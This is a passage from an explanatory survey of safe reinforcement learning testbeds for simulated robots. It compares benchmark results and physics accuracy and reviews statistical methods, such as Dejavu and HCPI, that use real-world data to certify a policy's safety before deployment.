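With Point and Car, the two methods with an adjustable penalty removed nearly all of the excess cost and kept between 35 and 57 percent of the reward. With Doggo, they got almost no reward. CPO got more reward, but its excess cost on Doggo was higher than that of PPO, which ignores safety costs.

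In Safety Gym, plain PPO learned to walk Doggo to its goals, and the safe methods avoided the hazards with Point and Car, so neither task was too hard on its own. The safe methods failed with Doggo, where they had to learn both at once. This is the best evidence in Safety Gym for simulators with accurate physics, because a testbed in which walking is trivial could not have produced this failure.

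Ray and colleagues used only three random seeds and tuned the methods by hand, and they warn that better tuning might improve the results. They trained Doggo for 100 million steps, a fifth of what each HASARD agent received. Simulators that run physics on a GPU, such as CRAX, make longer training practical, and the extra training might close some of the gap.

Safety Gym also has HASARD's weakness that an idle agent is nearly always safe. It has no cost for falling over, and Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that it should stay upright even when it moves randomly, an advantage that a real walking robot doesn't have.

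### Limits on speed and joint angles

Safety-Gymnasium kept these tasks and added two robots: a racing car with realistic steering and a four-legged "Ant". Ji and colleagues also introduced constraints on how a robot's own body moves. In the velocity tasks, six simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a swimmer, earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit.

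PPO moves the robots quickly but exceeds the speed limit almost all the time. With Ant, it earned a reward of 5,900 with a cost of 944, while PPOLag earned 3,222 with a cost of 5, well within the cost limit of 25. With the humanoid, PPO earned 9,118 with a cost of 960, and PPOLag earned 6,587 with a cost of 19.

In a game, a designer could enforce a speed limit by removing the "run" key, but Ant's speed depends on the torques at its eight joints and on the momentum it already has. The agent must therefore learn a way of walking that keeps it under the limit.

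In another set of tasks, one robot hand throws a ball and another catches it and puts it in place. The joint that moves the forefinger sideways can turn 20 degrees either way, but the agent incurs a cost whenever the joint goes beyond 10. A harder version also requires two joints that bend the finger to stay between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, though each can bend from 0 to 90. An operator might set such limits to spare a worn joint, and they can't be tested on an agent without fingers.

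The velocity tasks were fairly easy. In Ji and colleagues' results, the safe methods kept their cost within the limit in 44 of 48 combinations of method and body, although they write that every safe method did. The worst exception was TRPOLag with the humanoid, at a cost of 60. They also call the differences in reward between the methods negligible. A task that nearly every method solves about equally well is useful for finding bugs but can't do much to show which method is better.

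Ji and colleagues also object to how Safety Gym counts cost. By default, a robot incurs a cost of 1 whether it brushes a vase or sends it flying, even though MuJoCo has already computed how fast the vase moves. This weakens the case for Safety Gym in particular, since accurate contact forces add little to a safety score that ignores them.

Other suites extend the same approach. Bullet-Safety-Gym offers similar navigation tasks on a different physics engine, Bullet. *GUARD* (2023) lets researchers combine their own robots, tasks and constraints, and includes eight safe RL algorithms that learn only from data gathered by the current policy. Its developers say its constraint options comprehensively cover real-world safety requirements, which seems too strong. Ji and colleagues concede that their suite leaves out constraints that matter when people and machines work together, and hardly any testbed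 simulates people in detail.

### Disturbances and wrong parameters

None of the tasks so far tests the wet-floor problem, in which the physics changes after training. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a testbed built around this kind of error. It has only three systems: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The agent must either hold the system steady or make it follow a path such as a circle.

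In these tasks, the pole falls without a push from the cart, and the quadrotor drops without thrust. An agent that turns passive, as agents did in HASARD, therefore fails.

The testbed differs from Safety Gym in three other ways. It gives the agent the equations of motion in symbolic form, so that methods from control engineering can use them. It expresses constraints as conditions that must hold at every step, such as a maximum tilt or a maximum thrust, whereas a CMDP limits an average over episodes. It also lets researchers disturb the system: they can randomize the mass or the pole length, add noise or sudden jolts to the sensor readings and motor commands, or apply outside forces that imitate wind.

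The simplest of the three systems, the up-and-down quadrotor, shows why a wrong parameter matters. Its vertical acceleration is T/m − g, where T is the thrust and m is the mass. If the drone weighs 1 kilogram but its controller is set for 1.5, the controller commands 14.7 newtons of thrust to hover instead of 9.8. The drone then accelerates upwards at 4.9 m/s² and, if nothing corrects it, climbs 0.6 metres in the first half-second. A controller that measures height will correct the error, but the drone may reach the ceiling first.

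Yuan and colleagues compared several kinds of controller. LQR is a standard method that uses a linear approximation of the system's equations. PPO uses no model of the system. GP-MPC uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. It also estimates the model's error from data, and keeps further from the constraints where the model's predictions are uncertain. Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave GP-MPC an inaccurate model, with parameters overestimated by 150 percent.

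Even with the inaccurate model, GP-MPC needed far less data than the RL methods. PPO and SAC, another standard RL algorithm, took about 1,000 seconds of simulated time to perform as well as GP-MPC did before any training. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. It also needed far fewer examples to stop violating constraints than PPO with a "safety layer", a learned filter that adjusts risky actions. After enough training, the two violated the constraints about equally often. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the difference in learning speed to the model, so the comparison shows how much an inaccurate model helps rather than which method learns better.

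In one test, the drone's assigned path ran outside the allowed region, so it could not follow all of the path and stay inside. GP-MPC gave up some accuracy to stay inside, while PPO with the safety layer had trouble balancing the two aims. Such a conflict is useful in a safety test because it shows which aim a controller gives up.

Yuan and colleagues tested robustness on the cart and pole by changing the pole's length in one test and adding random noise to the force on the cart in another. PPO coped better with the changed length if it had trained on poles of many lengths, a small case of domain randomization. A variant called RAP, which trains against an opponent that pushes the cart, held up well against noise but less well against a changed pole length. LQR and GP-MPC seemed to suffer less from the changed length than the methods without a model. GP-MPC lost accuracy under noise, possibly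 because it chose actions less often, so the noise built up in between.

RAP's result matters most for choosing a testbed because an agent that resists one kind of disturbance may still fail under another. A single robustness score can therefore be misleading, so slippery floors, delayed motor responses and incorrect masses need separate tests.

None of this involved a real drone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real-robot experiments will eventually matter, but they stayed in simulation to make the testbed easy to use. Tomilin and colleagues describe safe-control-gym as effective for transfer from simulation to reality, but the 2021 paper has no hardware results to support this. It does cite earlier work that applied one of its methods, a filter called a control barrier function, to a Segway and a quadrotor. That work is evidence for the method but offers little evidence about the simulator.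 *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis on the same testbed, treats transfer as a measure of safety, along with robustness and constraint satisfaction.

### Are the tasks just navigation on a flat floor?

Tomilin and colleagues designed HASARD partly in response to Safety-Gymnasium, which they criticize sharply. Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks run on a 3D physics engine, but nothing in them moves vertically, so they all reduce to reaching a target on a flat map without hitting anything. The hazards stand still or follow fixed paths, and higher levels only add obstacles. In their view, the physics contributes only "a layer of control difficulty" and slows the simulation.

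Tomilin and colleagues extend the criticism to the rest of the suite. They argue that the six velocity tasks share one objective and could count as a single task with different robot bodies, and that Goal, Button, Push and Circle (in which a robot runs laps around a ring) are all variations on navigation. They also argue that a single HASARD task varies at least as much between its levels as these tasks do from one another.

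Much of this is correct. Ray and colleagues themselves describe the harder levels as having more hazards rather than new kinds of problem. The Point robot can move only in the plane, and the floor hazards have no height. HASARD offers more to someone who wants to study planning, memory or the recognition of dangers.

However, HASARD's account of the older testbeds contains mistakes. It says that Safety Gym uses the pycolab engine, but Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo. Pycolab is software for two-dimensional grid games, and DeepMind used it for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. HASARD's own comparison table contradicts the statement, since it correctly lists Safety Gym as three-dimensional with continuous actions. The table also lists Safety Gym as having no difficulty levels, though it has three, and Safety-Gymnasium as having no randomness, though Ji and colleagues describe its navigation tasks as highly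 random. These errors make the older suites look simpler than they are, but they don't affect the point about flat maps.

Movement on a flat map can still pose a serious safety problem. Cars drive on a nearly flat surface, and the stopping-distance example needs only one dimension. In both cases, the danger comes from speed, mass and grip, which the map doesn't show.

Changing the robot's body also has a larger effect than the phrase "control difficulty" implies. Ji and colleagues ran the Level 1 Goal task with five robots. The table gives reward before the slash and cost after it, and the last column gives the share of PPO's reward that PPOLag kept.

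| Robot | PPO | PPOLag (limit 25) | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.32 / 48.20 | 12.46 / 37.62 | 47% |
| Car | 32.57 / 58.91 | 14.57 / 9.84 | 45% |
| Racecar | 11.29 / 106.40 | 2.90 / 12.70 | 26% |
| Ant | 82.02 / 45.30 | 21.33 / 23.60 | 26% |
| Doggo | 43.10 / 57.10 | 2.00 / 0.00 | 5% |

The map, the hazards and the algorithm are the same in every row. PPOLag kept nearly half the reward with Point but exceeded the limit, while with Doggo it broke no rules but made almost no progress. Anyone who tested the method on only one of these robots would be misled about how it behaves on the others.

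Doggo can learn to walk under a constraint. In Circle, where the robot must stay between fixed boundaries, PPOLag kept 77 percent of PPO's reward at a cost of 11.5. Doggo's trouble in Goal probably comes from having to learn to walk while hazards appear in new places every episode. Tomilin and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Doom, when the full set of controls sharply reduced PPOLag's reward. Their own result suggests that control difficulty affects safety too much to dismiss.

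The strongest reply is that some constraints make sense only for a body with mass. The quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane is a good example. Its motion follows these two equations, in which θ is the tilt and T the total thrust:

sideways acceleration = sin θ · T/m

vertical acceleration = cos θ · T/m − g

To brake without losing height, the drone has to tilt backwards and increase its thrust so that its vertical acceleration stays at zero. It then slows down at g·tan θ, where θ is the tilt angle. At 30 degrees this is 5.7 m/s², enough to stop from 2 metres per second within 0.35 metres, ignoring the time it takes to tilt. If a safety rule caps the tilt at 10 degrees, perhaps to protect a load, braking drops to 1.7 m/s² and the stopping distance more than triples to 1.16 metres. The drone must then fly more slowly or keep further from walls. An agent in Doom never faces this trade-off,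 because its posture doesn't affect its ability to stop.

Existing testbeds use only part of this potential. Safety-Gymnasium limits speed and finger angles, and safe-control-gym can limit tilt and thrust. But neither Safety Gym nor Safety-Gymnasium constrains where a walking robot puts its feet, for example on the edge of a step or on someone's hand. MuJoCo tracks every foot, so researchers could add such a constraint without changing the engine. The reply to Tomilin and colleagues therefore defends physics simulators better than it defends the tasks researchers have built with them.

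### How accurate is "accurate"?

Physics simulators are more accurate than Doom, but they still simplify a lot. Contact is the hardest part to simulate. When a hard foot strikes a hard floor, both deform slightly and the forces change within a fraction of a millisecond, but a simulator advances in steps of a millisecond or more.

Modelling the contact between a robot's foot and the floor as a spring shows why stiff contacts need short time steps. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k oscillates at an angular frequency of √(k/m). With semi-implicit Euler, a common method of updating positions, the simulation becomes unstable unless the time step is shorter than 2/√(k/m). For a 1-kilogram foot and a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, the step must be below 2 milliseconds. Making the floor a hundred times softer allows steps ten times as long, but a foot at rest then sinks about 1 millimetre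 into the floor instead of a hundredth of a millimetre.

MuJoCo uses a more sophisticated method to solve for contact forces, but it also softens contacts to keep the computation stable. Bodies can therefore overlap slightly, and an object that should stay put on a slope can creep downhill. This matters little for a cart on a level floor, but more for a gripper that holds a cup by friction alone, where creep might determine whether the cup falls.

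Safety costs can magnify small errors because they often depend on a threshold. The braking robot stopped 5 centimetres from the wall at a friction of 0.8. At any friction below 0.68 it hits the wall, so a simulator that overestimates friction by about 18 percent can miss a collision. The same error would change the robot's average speed very little, so a researcher who looked only at reward might not notice it.

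An engine can also solve the correct equations with inaccurate physical settings. In the settings Ji and colleagues list for their robot hand, every joint has zero friction, and five have a damping value of 3.4 × 10³⁸. That is roughly the largest number a standard 32-bit format can store, so it can't be a measurement. Researchers can adjust these values, but with the published ones even an accurate engine simulates an idealised hand.

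The sensors are idealised as well. Safety Gym's default lidar doesn't simulate measurement. Ji and colleagues found that the alternative, which traces rays through the scene, had a bug that made it miss low-lying objects. A robot that relied on it could run into a low obstacle even if its policy was sound. Real sensor readings are noisy and delayed, but of the testbeds described here, only safe-control-gym makes sensor noise a central feature.

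Two engines can produce different results for the same robot because they model contact differently. Little published evidence shows which engine is closest to reality. Kaup and colleagues note that quantitative comparisons for RL are rare and that engine developers often carry them out themselves. Their review gives all nine engines full marks for rigid-body motion. They based these marks on documentation and earlier publications rather than on measurements against real machines, so the marks don't show which engine is most accurate.

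Researchers could do more to check whether their results depend on the physics engine. Gazebo, a robot simulator in the same review, lets users switch between four engines. If a policy stays within its cost limit under one and exceeds it under another, the result depends on the engine's approximations. This sim-to-sim test takes little effort, though agreement among all four would not prove that any of them matches reality. Most of the field also shares the approximations of one engine, MuJoCo. By September 2023, 3,827 publications had cited it, compared with 1,308 for PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet.

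Ji and colleagues retuned the Point and Car robots because both shook too much in Safety Gym. Scores from their suite are therefore not strictly comparable with Safety Gym scores, even though the task names are almost the same.

### A game engine with realistic water

Physical detail can also come from a game engine. *Aquatic Navigation* (Corsi, Camponogara and Farinelli, 2024) presents a testbed for underwater vehicles that runs on the game engine Unity. A plug-in called ZibraAI Liquids simulates the water as a large number of particles. According to its developers' early tests, it can simulate 300,000 particles in 7 milliseconds on a modest graphics card. The agent receives 31 numbers from distance sensors, its own speed and rotation, and the direction of its target, but no images. It has to reach the target without hitting the walls of a cave.

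This reverses the usual pairing of game engines with images and robotics simulators with exact numbers. Corsi and colleagues even say that MuJoCo and Bullet often give up physical accuracy for speed, and they present game engines as a remedy. They have a point about moving water, since the older safe RL suites have nothing comparable.

To test the effect of the water, they first steered a vehicle through the cave by hand with the water forces switched off. A second vehicle then repeated the same actions in a current and hit the walls three times. This shows that a plan made without the current is unsafe with it, much like the braking policy on a wet floor. Because the second vehicle couldn't react to the current, the test measures the strength of the disturbance and doesn't show that a trained agent would crash.

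Corsi and colleagues trained PPO in a series of caves. The first was wide and had no current, the second had narrow passages, and the third had many bends and fast water. Compared with training on the whole task at once, this gradual approach barely changed the reward but clearly reduced collisions in unfamiliar caves, so reporting only reward would have missed most of the benefit. In HASARD, easier levels mainly helped agents earn more reward.

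Corsi and colleagues also tested the agent in a 3D model of Porth yr Ogof, a real cave in South Wales. It explored the whole cave without a catastrophic collision, but closer analysis showed that it was still unsafe in some situations. The cave's shape came from real data, but they chose the settings for the liquid by trying several and keeping those that best suited their research. Unity's variable time step is a further risk, since simulating water takes a lot of computation. Before trusting the collision counts, a researcher would have to check that the time step stayed constant and compare the simulated currents with measured ones.

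## The case for making real-world data the judge

Every check on a simulator requires real measurements. Checking a simulated water current, for example, requires measuring a real one. Some researchers therefore want to use real data to decide whether a policy is safe, whatever simulator its developers trained it in.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in simulation, but in 2019 they predicted that some problems would be too hard to simulate and that researchers would start training agents directly in the real world. Their main example was interaction between people and AI systems, which depends on human responses that physics engines don't compute. They mention question-answering systems that could mislead someone in a medical emergency, and recommender systems that could show people extremist content.

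Most training still happens in simulation. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train in simulation and use real data only to decide whether to deploy.

### Why an accurate simulator rarely proves safety

A developer could try to avoid real tests by measuring a policy's cost in simulation and adding an allowance for the simulator's error. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for this allowance. The policy's real cost differs from its simulated cost by at most:

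gap = c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ))

Here c_max is the largest possible cost per step and γ is the discount factor. The errors ε₀ and ε_T both lie between 0 and 1. The error ε₀ measures how much the simulated starting conditions differ from the real ones, while ε_T measures how much the simulated next step differs from the real one, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. If ε_T is 0.01, the simulator's probability for any event on the next step is off by at most one percentage point on average.

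With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the starting conditions match perfectly, a dynamics error of 1 percent gives a gap of 100 × (0.99 × 0.01/0.01) = 99, so a policy with no cost in simulation could have a real cost of 99. With an error of 0.01 percent, the gap is about 1. Tangri and Calliess use cost limits between 1.4 and 8 in their experiments, so the formula would be of little use to them unless the simulator's error were about that small.

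The gap is so large because one wrong step can raise the cost of every step after it. A robot that tips over into a hazard may incur the full cost for the rest of the episode, a total of up to 100. The discounted number of steps on which an error can have this effect is 99, and 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99.

The formula describes the worst case, but reality can come close to it. Suppose a simulated robot never tips over, while the real one has a 1 percent chance of tipping over at each step and then stays in a hazard zone. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is about 50. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the real cost is 0.98, almost exactly the gap the formula allows.

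Ordinary physics simulators do even worse by this measure, because they usually predict a single next state. If the simulator places a robot 5.0 centimetres from a wall and the real robot is 5.1 centimetres away, the predicted and actual states don't match, so the error is 1 even though the extra millimetre does no harm. A measure based on distance would give a smaller error, but the error could also be small when a millimetre determines whether the robot touches the wall.

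Developers also need real data to measure the error. To be 95 percent confident that one kind of failure happens in fewer than 0.01 percent of steps, they would have to record about 30,000 real steps without seeing it. With that much real data, they could test the policy directly.

### Testing a policy before it acts

Running an untested policy on a real machine is dangerous, so it would help to estimate how it would perform from records of a policy already in use. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) do this with importance sampling, which weights each recorded event according to how likely the new policy would have been to act the same way.

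Suppose a delivery robot goes through a doorway fast 20 percent of the time and slowly otherwise. Half of its fast passes end in a collision, and none of its slow ones do, so 1,000 recorded passes include 100 collisions. A new policy would go fast 40 percent of the time, which is twice as often, so each recorded collision counts double and the estimate for the new policy is 200 collisions. This is correct, since 400 of its 1,000 passes would be fast and half of those would end in a collision. The estimate doesn't require knowing the collision rate in advance or simulating the doorway.

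In high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error, δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find a candidate policy and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the minimum. Thomas and colleagues keep the test data separate because anyone who tries many candidates on the same data will eventually find one that passes by luck.

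The strict version of HCPI found an improvement with 900 recorded episodes on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. With a better search for candidate policies, it found one with 400, and versions with approximate confidence bounds needed as few as 50. With δ set at 5 percent, HCPI wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two test problems, one of which used real data from online advertising.

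The guarantee covers one test at a time, which is a problem for systems that keep updating. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" stated that over k rounds the chance of approving at least one bad policy was at most 2δ, where δ is the limit for a single test. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. If δ is 5 percent, the corrected limit reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds, so a company that updates its robots every week would have no guarantee left after five months.

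### How Dejavu works

Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, to keep a single guarantee over any number of updates. It works as follows:

1. A trusted policy runs on the real system, which they call the production environment, and the developer records its episodes.
2. The developer trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the trusted policy and penalising departures from it, and then freezes the candidate.
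3. Importance sampling turns the recorded episodes into an estimate of the candidate's real cost. Dejavu caps the weight of any event at about 2.7.
4. Dejavu computes an upper bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate replaces the trusted policy. Otherwise the developer records more episodes and computes the bound again.
5. If the candidate uses up its data budget or has little prospect of passing, the trusted policy stays in place. The developer trains another candidate and tests it on the same records, adding more if necessary.

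The upper bound comes from an imaginary betting game. Take some hypothetical average cost m, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each recorded episode, bets that its cost Y will come out below m:

new money = old money × (1 + λ(m − Y))

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m or higher, the odds are fair or worse, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. A gambler who does reach 20 has therefore found strong evidence that the true average is below m. With a 5 percent error allowance, the upper bound is the highest m that the gambler has not yet beaten in this way. If every episode has zero cost, for example, beating m = 0.1 takes 56 episodes at the largest bet that Dejavu permits.

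The 5 percent covers all of the gambler's bets together, so the developer can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing this with an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would be invalid, because each extra look is another chance for the candidate to pass by luck.

Dejavu also divides a fixed error allowance, 7.5 percent in the experiments, among all future tests. Half goes to candidates tested while the first trusted policy is in place, a sixth to those tested under the second, a twelfth to those under the third, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however long the system runs. When a candidate passes, its share carries over to the next test. This is valid because if the candidate was safe, no error occurred, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later tests can't make it fail again. If every candidate passes,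 the allowance per test settles at about 4.8 percent instead of shrinking toward zero.

Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5 percent for the possibility that the starting policy was unsafe. They prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of ever deploying a policy above the cost limit is at most 10 percent.

### What a bad simulator costs

The proof holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, because the simulator only produces the candidate policy. The recorded episodes come from the real system, and the weights depend only on the two policies.

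A bad simulator makes the method slower. If the simulator is too optimistic, its candidates have higher real costs than expected, which leaves less slack below the limit. Halving the slack at least doubles the number of episodes needed to pass when the range of possible values dominates, and roughly quadruples it when random variation dominates. If a candidate's real cost is above the limit, its chance of passing stays within the error allowance, however much data is collected.

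Testing even a good candidate takes a lot of data. In one of the experiments, the limit is 5, but the weighted cost of an episode can reach 272, which is the maximum cost of 100 multiplied by the weight cap. The test must therefore show that the average weighted cost is below 2 percent of the possible range. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, the first test would take at least 425 episodes of 1,000 steps each, on average, for a candidate with no cost, and at least 850 for one at half the limit.

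### Tests in a simulated "real world"

Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The first two tasks in the table come from CRAX, and the third is a small grid. The limits apply to discounted cost.

| Task | What adds cost | Limit | How "production" differs from the training simulator | Production steps used by Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10 to 30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, joint damping up to 20% lower | 9.57 million |
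| PointGoal | Entering a hazard or touching a wall | 8 | Motors 10 to 30% stronger, damping 10 to 35% lower, slightly different mass, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30 to 40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

The experiments compared Dejavu with three other methods. CPO trained directly in production. HCPI collected production data, then used a fifth of it to propose each candidate policy and the rest to test that policy. SPiDR trained in simulation, with a penalty for visiting states where the predictions of randomized simulators differed, and deployed every policy without testing it.

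CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. The other three methods stayed safe, and Dejavu earned the most reward among them. HCPI hardly improved on the starting policy.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of Dejavu's test. HCPI trained each candidate on only 64 production episodes, whereas Dejavu used 4.1 million simulated steps per candidate, so better candidates may account for much of the difference. On the two CRAX tasks, SPiDR got at most 30 rounds of training, compared with Dejavu's 50, and had a stronger penalty for departing from the previous policy. On the other hand, Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's safety penalty by trying several values in each production environment, but its official total of zero production steps excludes those trials.

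All the production environments were simulations too, which made it possible to measure the true cost of each deployed policy over hundreds or thousands of extra episodes. That would be impractical on most robots. But it also makes the experiments a sim-to-sim test. They show that Dejavu works despite incorrect motor strengths and delays, but they don't test it with worn gears, dirty sensors or people. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10 percent guarantee by observation, because even with no violations in 20 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

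The data would take less time to collect than its size suggests. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second would need about 133 hours to collect 9.57 million steps, and a fleet of 100 would need less than an hour and a half. The trusted policy can do useful work during collection, and recording the data adds no new risk.

### Where the guarantee could fail

Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from. Tangri and Calliess suggest that this could be an existing controller, or that the developer could check the starting policy on its own real episodes. But then somebody has to run that policy before knowing whether it is safe. In the two CRAX tasks, they chose among starting policies by testing them under the most adverse production settings, which a developer who doesn't know the real settings couldn't do.

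The starting policy must also act with some randomness. A robot that always goes through the doorway slowly leaves no record of what happens at high speed, so no weighting of its data can estimate the risk of going fast. Many conventional controllers always respond to a given situation in the same way, so a developer would have to add random variation to their actions, and this variation must be safe.

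The proof's weakest assumption in practice is that weights never reach the cap of 2.7. An event's weight is the product of the ratios at every step so far. If the candidate is 1 percent more likely than the trusted policy to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the weight grows to about 21,000. The cap prevents this, but it also shrinks some costs, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

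Tangri and Calliess report the average capped weight, which should be 1 if the cap never takes effect. It was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake, so the assumption failed in all three tasks and the proof does not strictly apply to any of them. If 20 percent of the weight were missing at every step in HalfCheetahVelocity, up to 20 points of cost could go uncounted, four times the task's limit. The real loss is probably much smaller, because weights tend to reach the cap late in an episode, when discounting has already reduced the costs. The deployed policies were safe, but this was easy to check only because the production environment was simulated. Raising the cap to 7.4 would reduce the problem, but a candidate with no cost would then need at least 1,170 episodes instead of 425.

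Dejavu also assumes that episodes are independent and that the real system never changes. The simulated production environments met both conditions automatically, so the experiments couldn't test what happens when either condition fails. Real robots wear out, and many run all day without a reset. A year of records from dry floors would not show how dangerous a wet floor is for the braking robot described earlier. Thomas and colleagues give a similar warning about HCPI and note that advertisers often retrain their systems daily because customers' behaviour changes. Tangri and Calliess leave changing systems to future work.

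This assumption is especially doubtful when people are involved. Pedestrians who are used to a slow robot may keep stepping in front of it after an update makes it faster, then learn to stay away. Records from the slow robot can't show how they will adapt. The interactions that led Ray and colleagues to expect training in the real world are therefore also hard to test with past records.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

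If a policy can run under supervision, perhaps behind a safety barrier, developers can test it directly. However, real trials are slow, and a few dozen give only a rough estimate of the success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that it takes about 100 real trials to measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points. With 20 trials, the margin of error is about 22 points in the worst case.

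Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use simulation to narrow the margin. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy in many simulated scenes and recreates a few of them with a real robot. It then corrects the simulated average by the average difference in the matched pairs:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

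Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 700 simulated scenes, but in 60 matched scenes its real success rate is 12 points lower than its simulated rate. Subtracting that difference gives an estimated real success rate of 68 percent. This works even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the bias is similar from scene to scene. If the difference between real and simulated scores varies more across scenes than the real scores themselves do, the simulated trials don't help.

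Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real trials, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that matching this precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25 percent more effort. A second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, gave savings of just over 20 percent. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared.

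More simulation can't overcome a weak correlation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, analyse a related method and derive the variance of its estimate:

variance = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × variance of a single real result

where n is the number of real trials, k the number of additional simulated ones and ρ the correlation. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance falls only by a factor of 1 − ρ². Halving the number of real trials therefore takes a correlation of about 0.71, and cutting it by 90 percent takes about 0.95. SureSim saved less than this formula would suggest, partly because its intervals carry a strict guarantee for small samples. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from the method in *Sim2Val* can miss the true value more often than promised.

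Matching real and simulated scenes is often impractical, for example when the available real data come from an older policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network on simulations, old records and data from other places to predict the real result. It then corrects the predictions using real results held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent in tests on driving and robot manipulation.

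*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) also uses the betting game. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators helps choose the bet, but whether the bet wins depends only on the real result. Simulators that predict the results well gain influence over later bets. As with Dejavu, bad simulators make the confidence interval wider but don't invalidate it. An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), used the same idea to produce a single best estimate.

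Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52 percent narrower than those of the methods they compared, and 32 percent narrower with 30 or fewer trials. They used results from a humanoid following joystick commands, a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum and a wheeled robot with an arm. They had no simulator for the last two, so they used made-up distributions of scores. This can work because each simulator contributes only a mean and a variance to the bets, and a wide enough range of guesses can supply those without any physics. For the humanoid, three MuJoCo variants did about as well as much larger sets of made-up distributions, and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

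All of these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues stress in *Sim2Val* that developers must separately examine the worst outcomes and known types of failure. Real data are scarcest for rare accidents. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 real episodes without an injury, which would take three weeks of nonstop operation if each episode lasted one minute. Developers who insist on real data for the final decision still have reason to search for rare failures in simulation, where they can run that many episodes without putting anyone at risk.

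## How simulation speed limits the experiments

A simulator's throughput is the number of steps it simulates per second, summed over all parallel copies of the environment. Higher throughput means more episodes in a given time and shorter training runs, so a research group can test more methods, tasks and random seeds. Published figures for safe RL testbeds range from 180 steps per second to about a million, partly because researchers ran the simulators differently and counted different things as a step.

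### Doom against Safety-Gymnasium

To show how much time a game engine saves, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag for two hours each on a HASARD task and a Safety-Gymnasium task, using the same computer. HASARD ran at 53,985 frames a second, about 300 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium's 180. PPOLag updated its policy 15 times a second in HASARD and about once every 33 seconds in Safety-Gymnasium.

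This comparison changes the training software as well as the simulator. HASARD used Sample Factory, a program built for speed, and its standard settings run 320 copies of the game at once. Safety-Gymnasium used the default settings of a different library, OmniSafe, and Tomilin and colleagues attribute its low speed to a lack of effective parallelization. HASARD's throughput comes to only 169 frames a second per copy, although the Doom engine alone can draw up to 7,000. A fairer test would have run both testbeds on Sample Factory, but Tomilin and colleagues expected the integration to take substantial effort.

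The two figures probably also count different things. In HASARD the agent chooses an action once every four frames. *Sample Factory* (2020), which introduced the training software, reports speed in frames, which gives a number four times as high as the number of decisions the learner processes. Tomilin and colleagues don't say whether they did the same, but they probably did. At 53,985 frames and 15.12 updates a second, each update used about 3,570 frames. That is closer to the 4,096 frames in a HASARD batch than to the batch's 1,024 decisions. If so, HASARD handled about 13,500 decisions a second.

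For CRAX, Tomilin and different colleagues measured Safety-Gymnasium again, this time running many copies in parallel. It reached between 3,000 and 20,000 steps a second, depending on the task, and the computer ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. These figures cover simulation only, whereas HASARD's 13,500 decisions a second included drawing an image for each decision and training a network on it. Doom is therefore probably still faster, but by far less than a factor of 300.

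### CRAX moves the physics to a GPU

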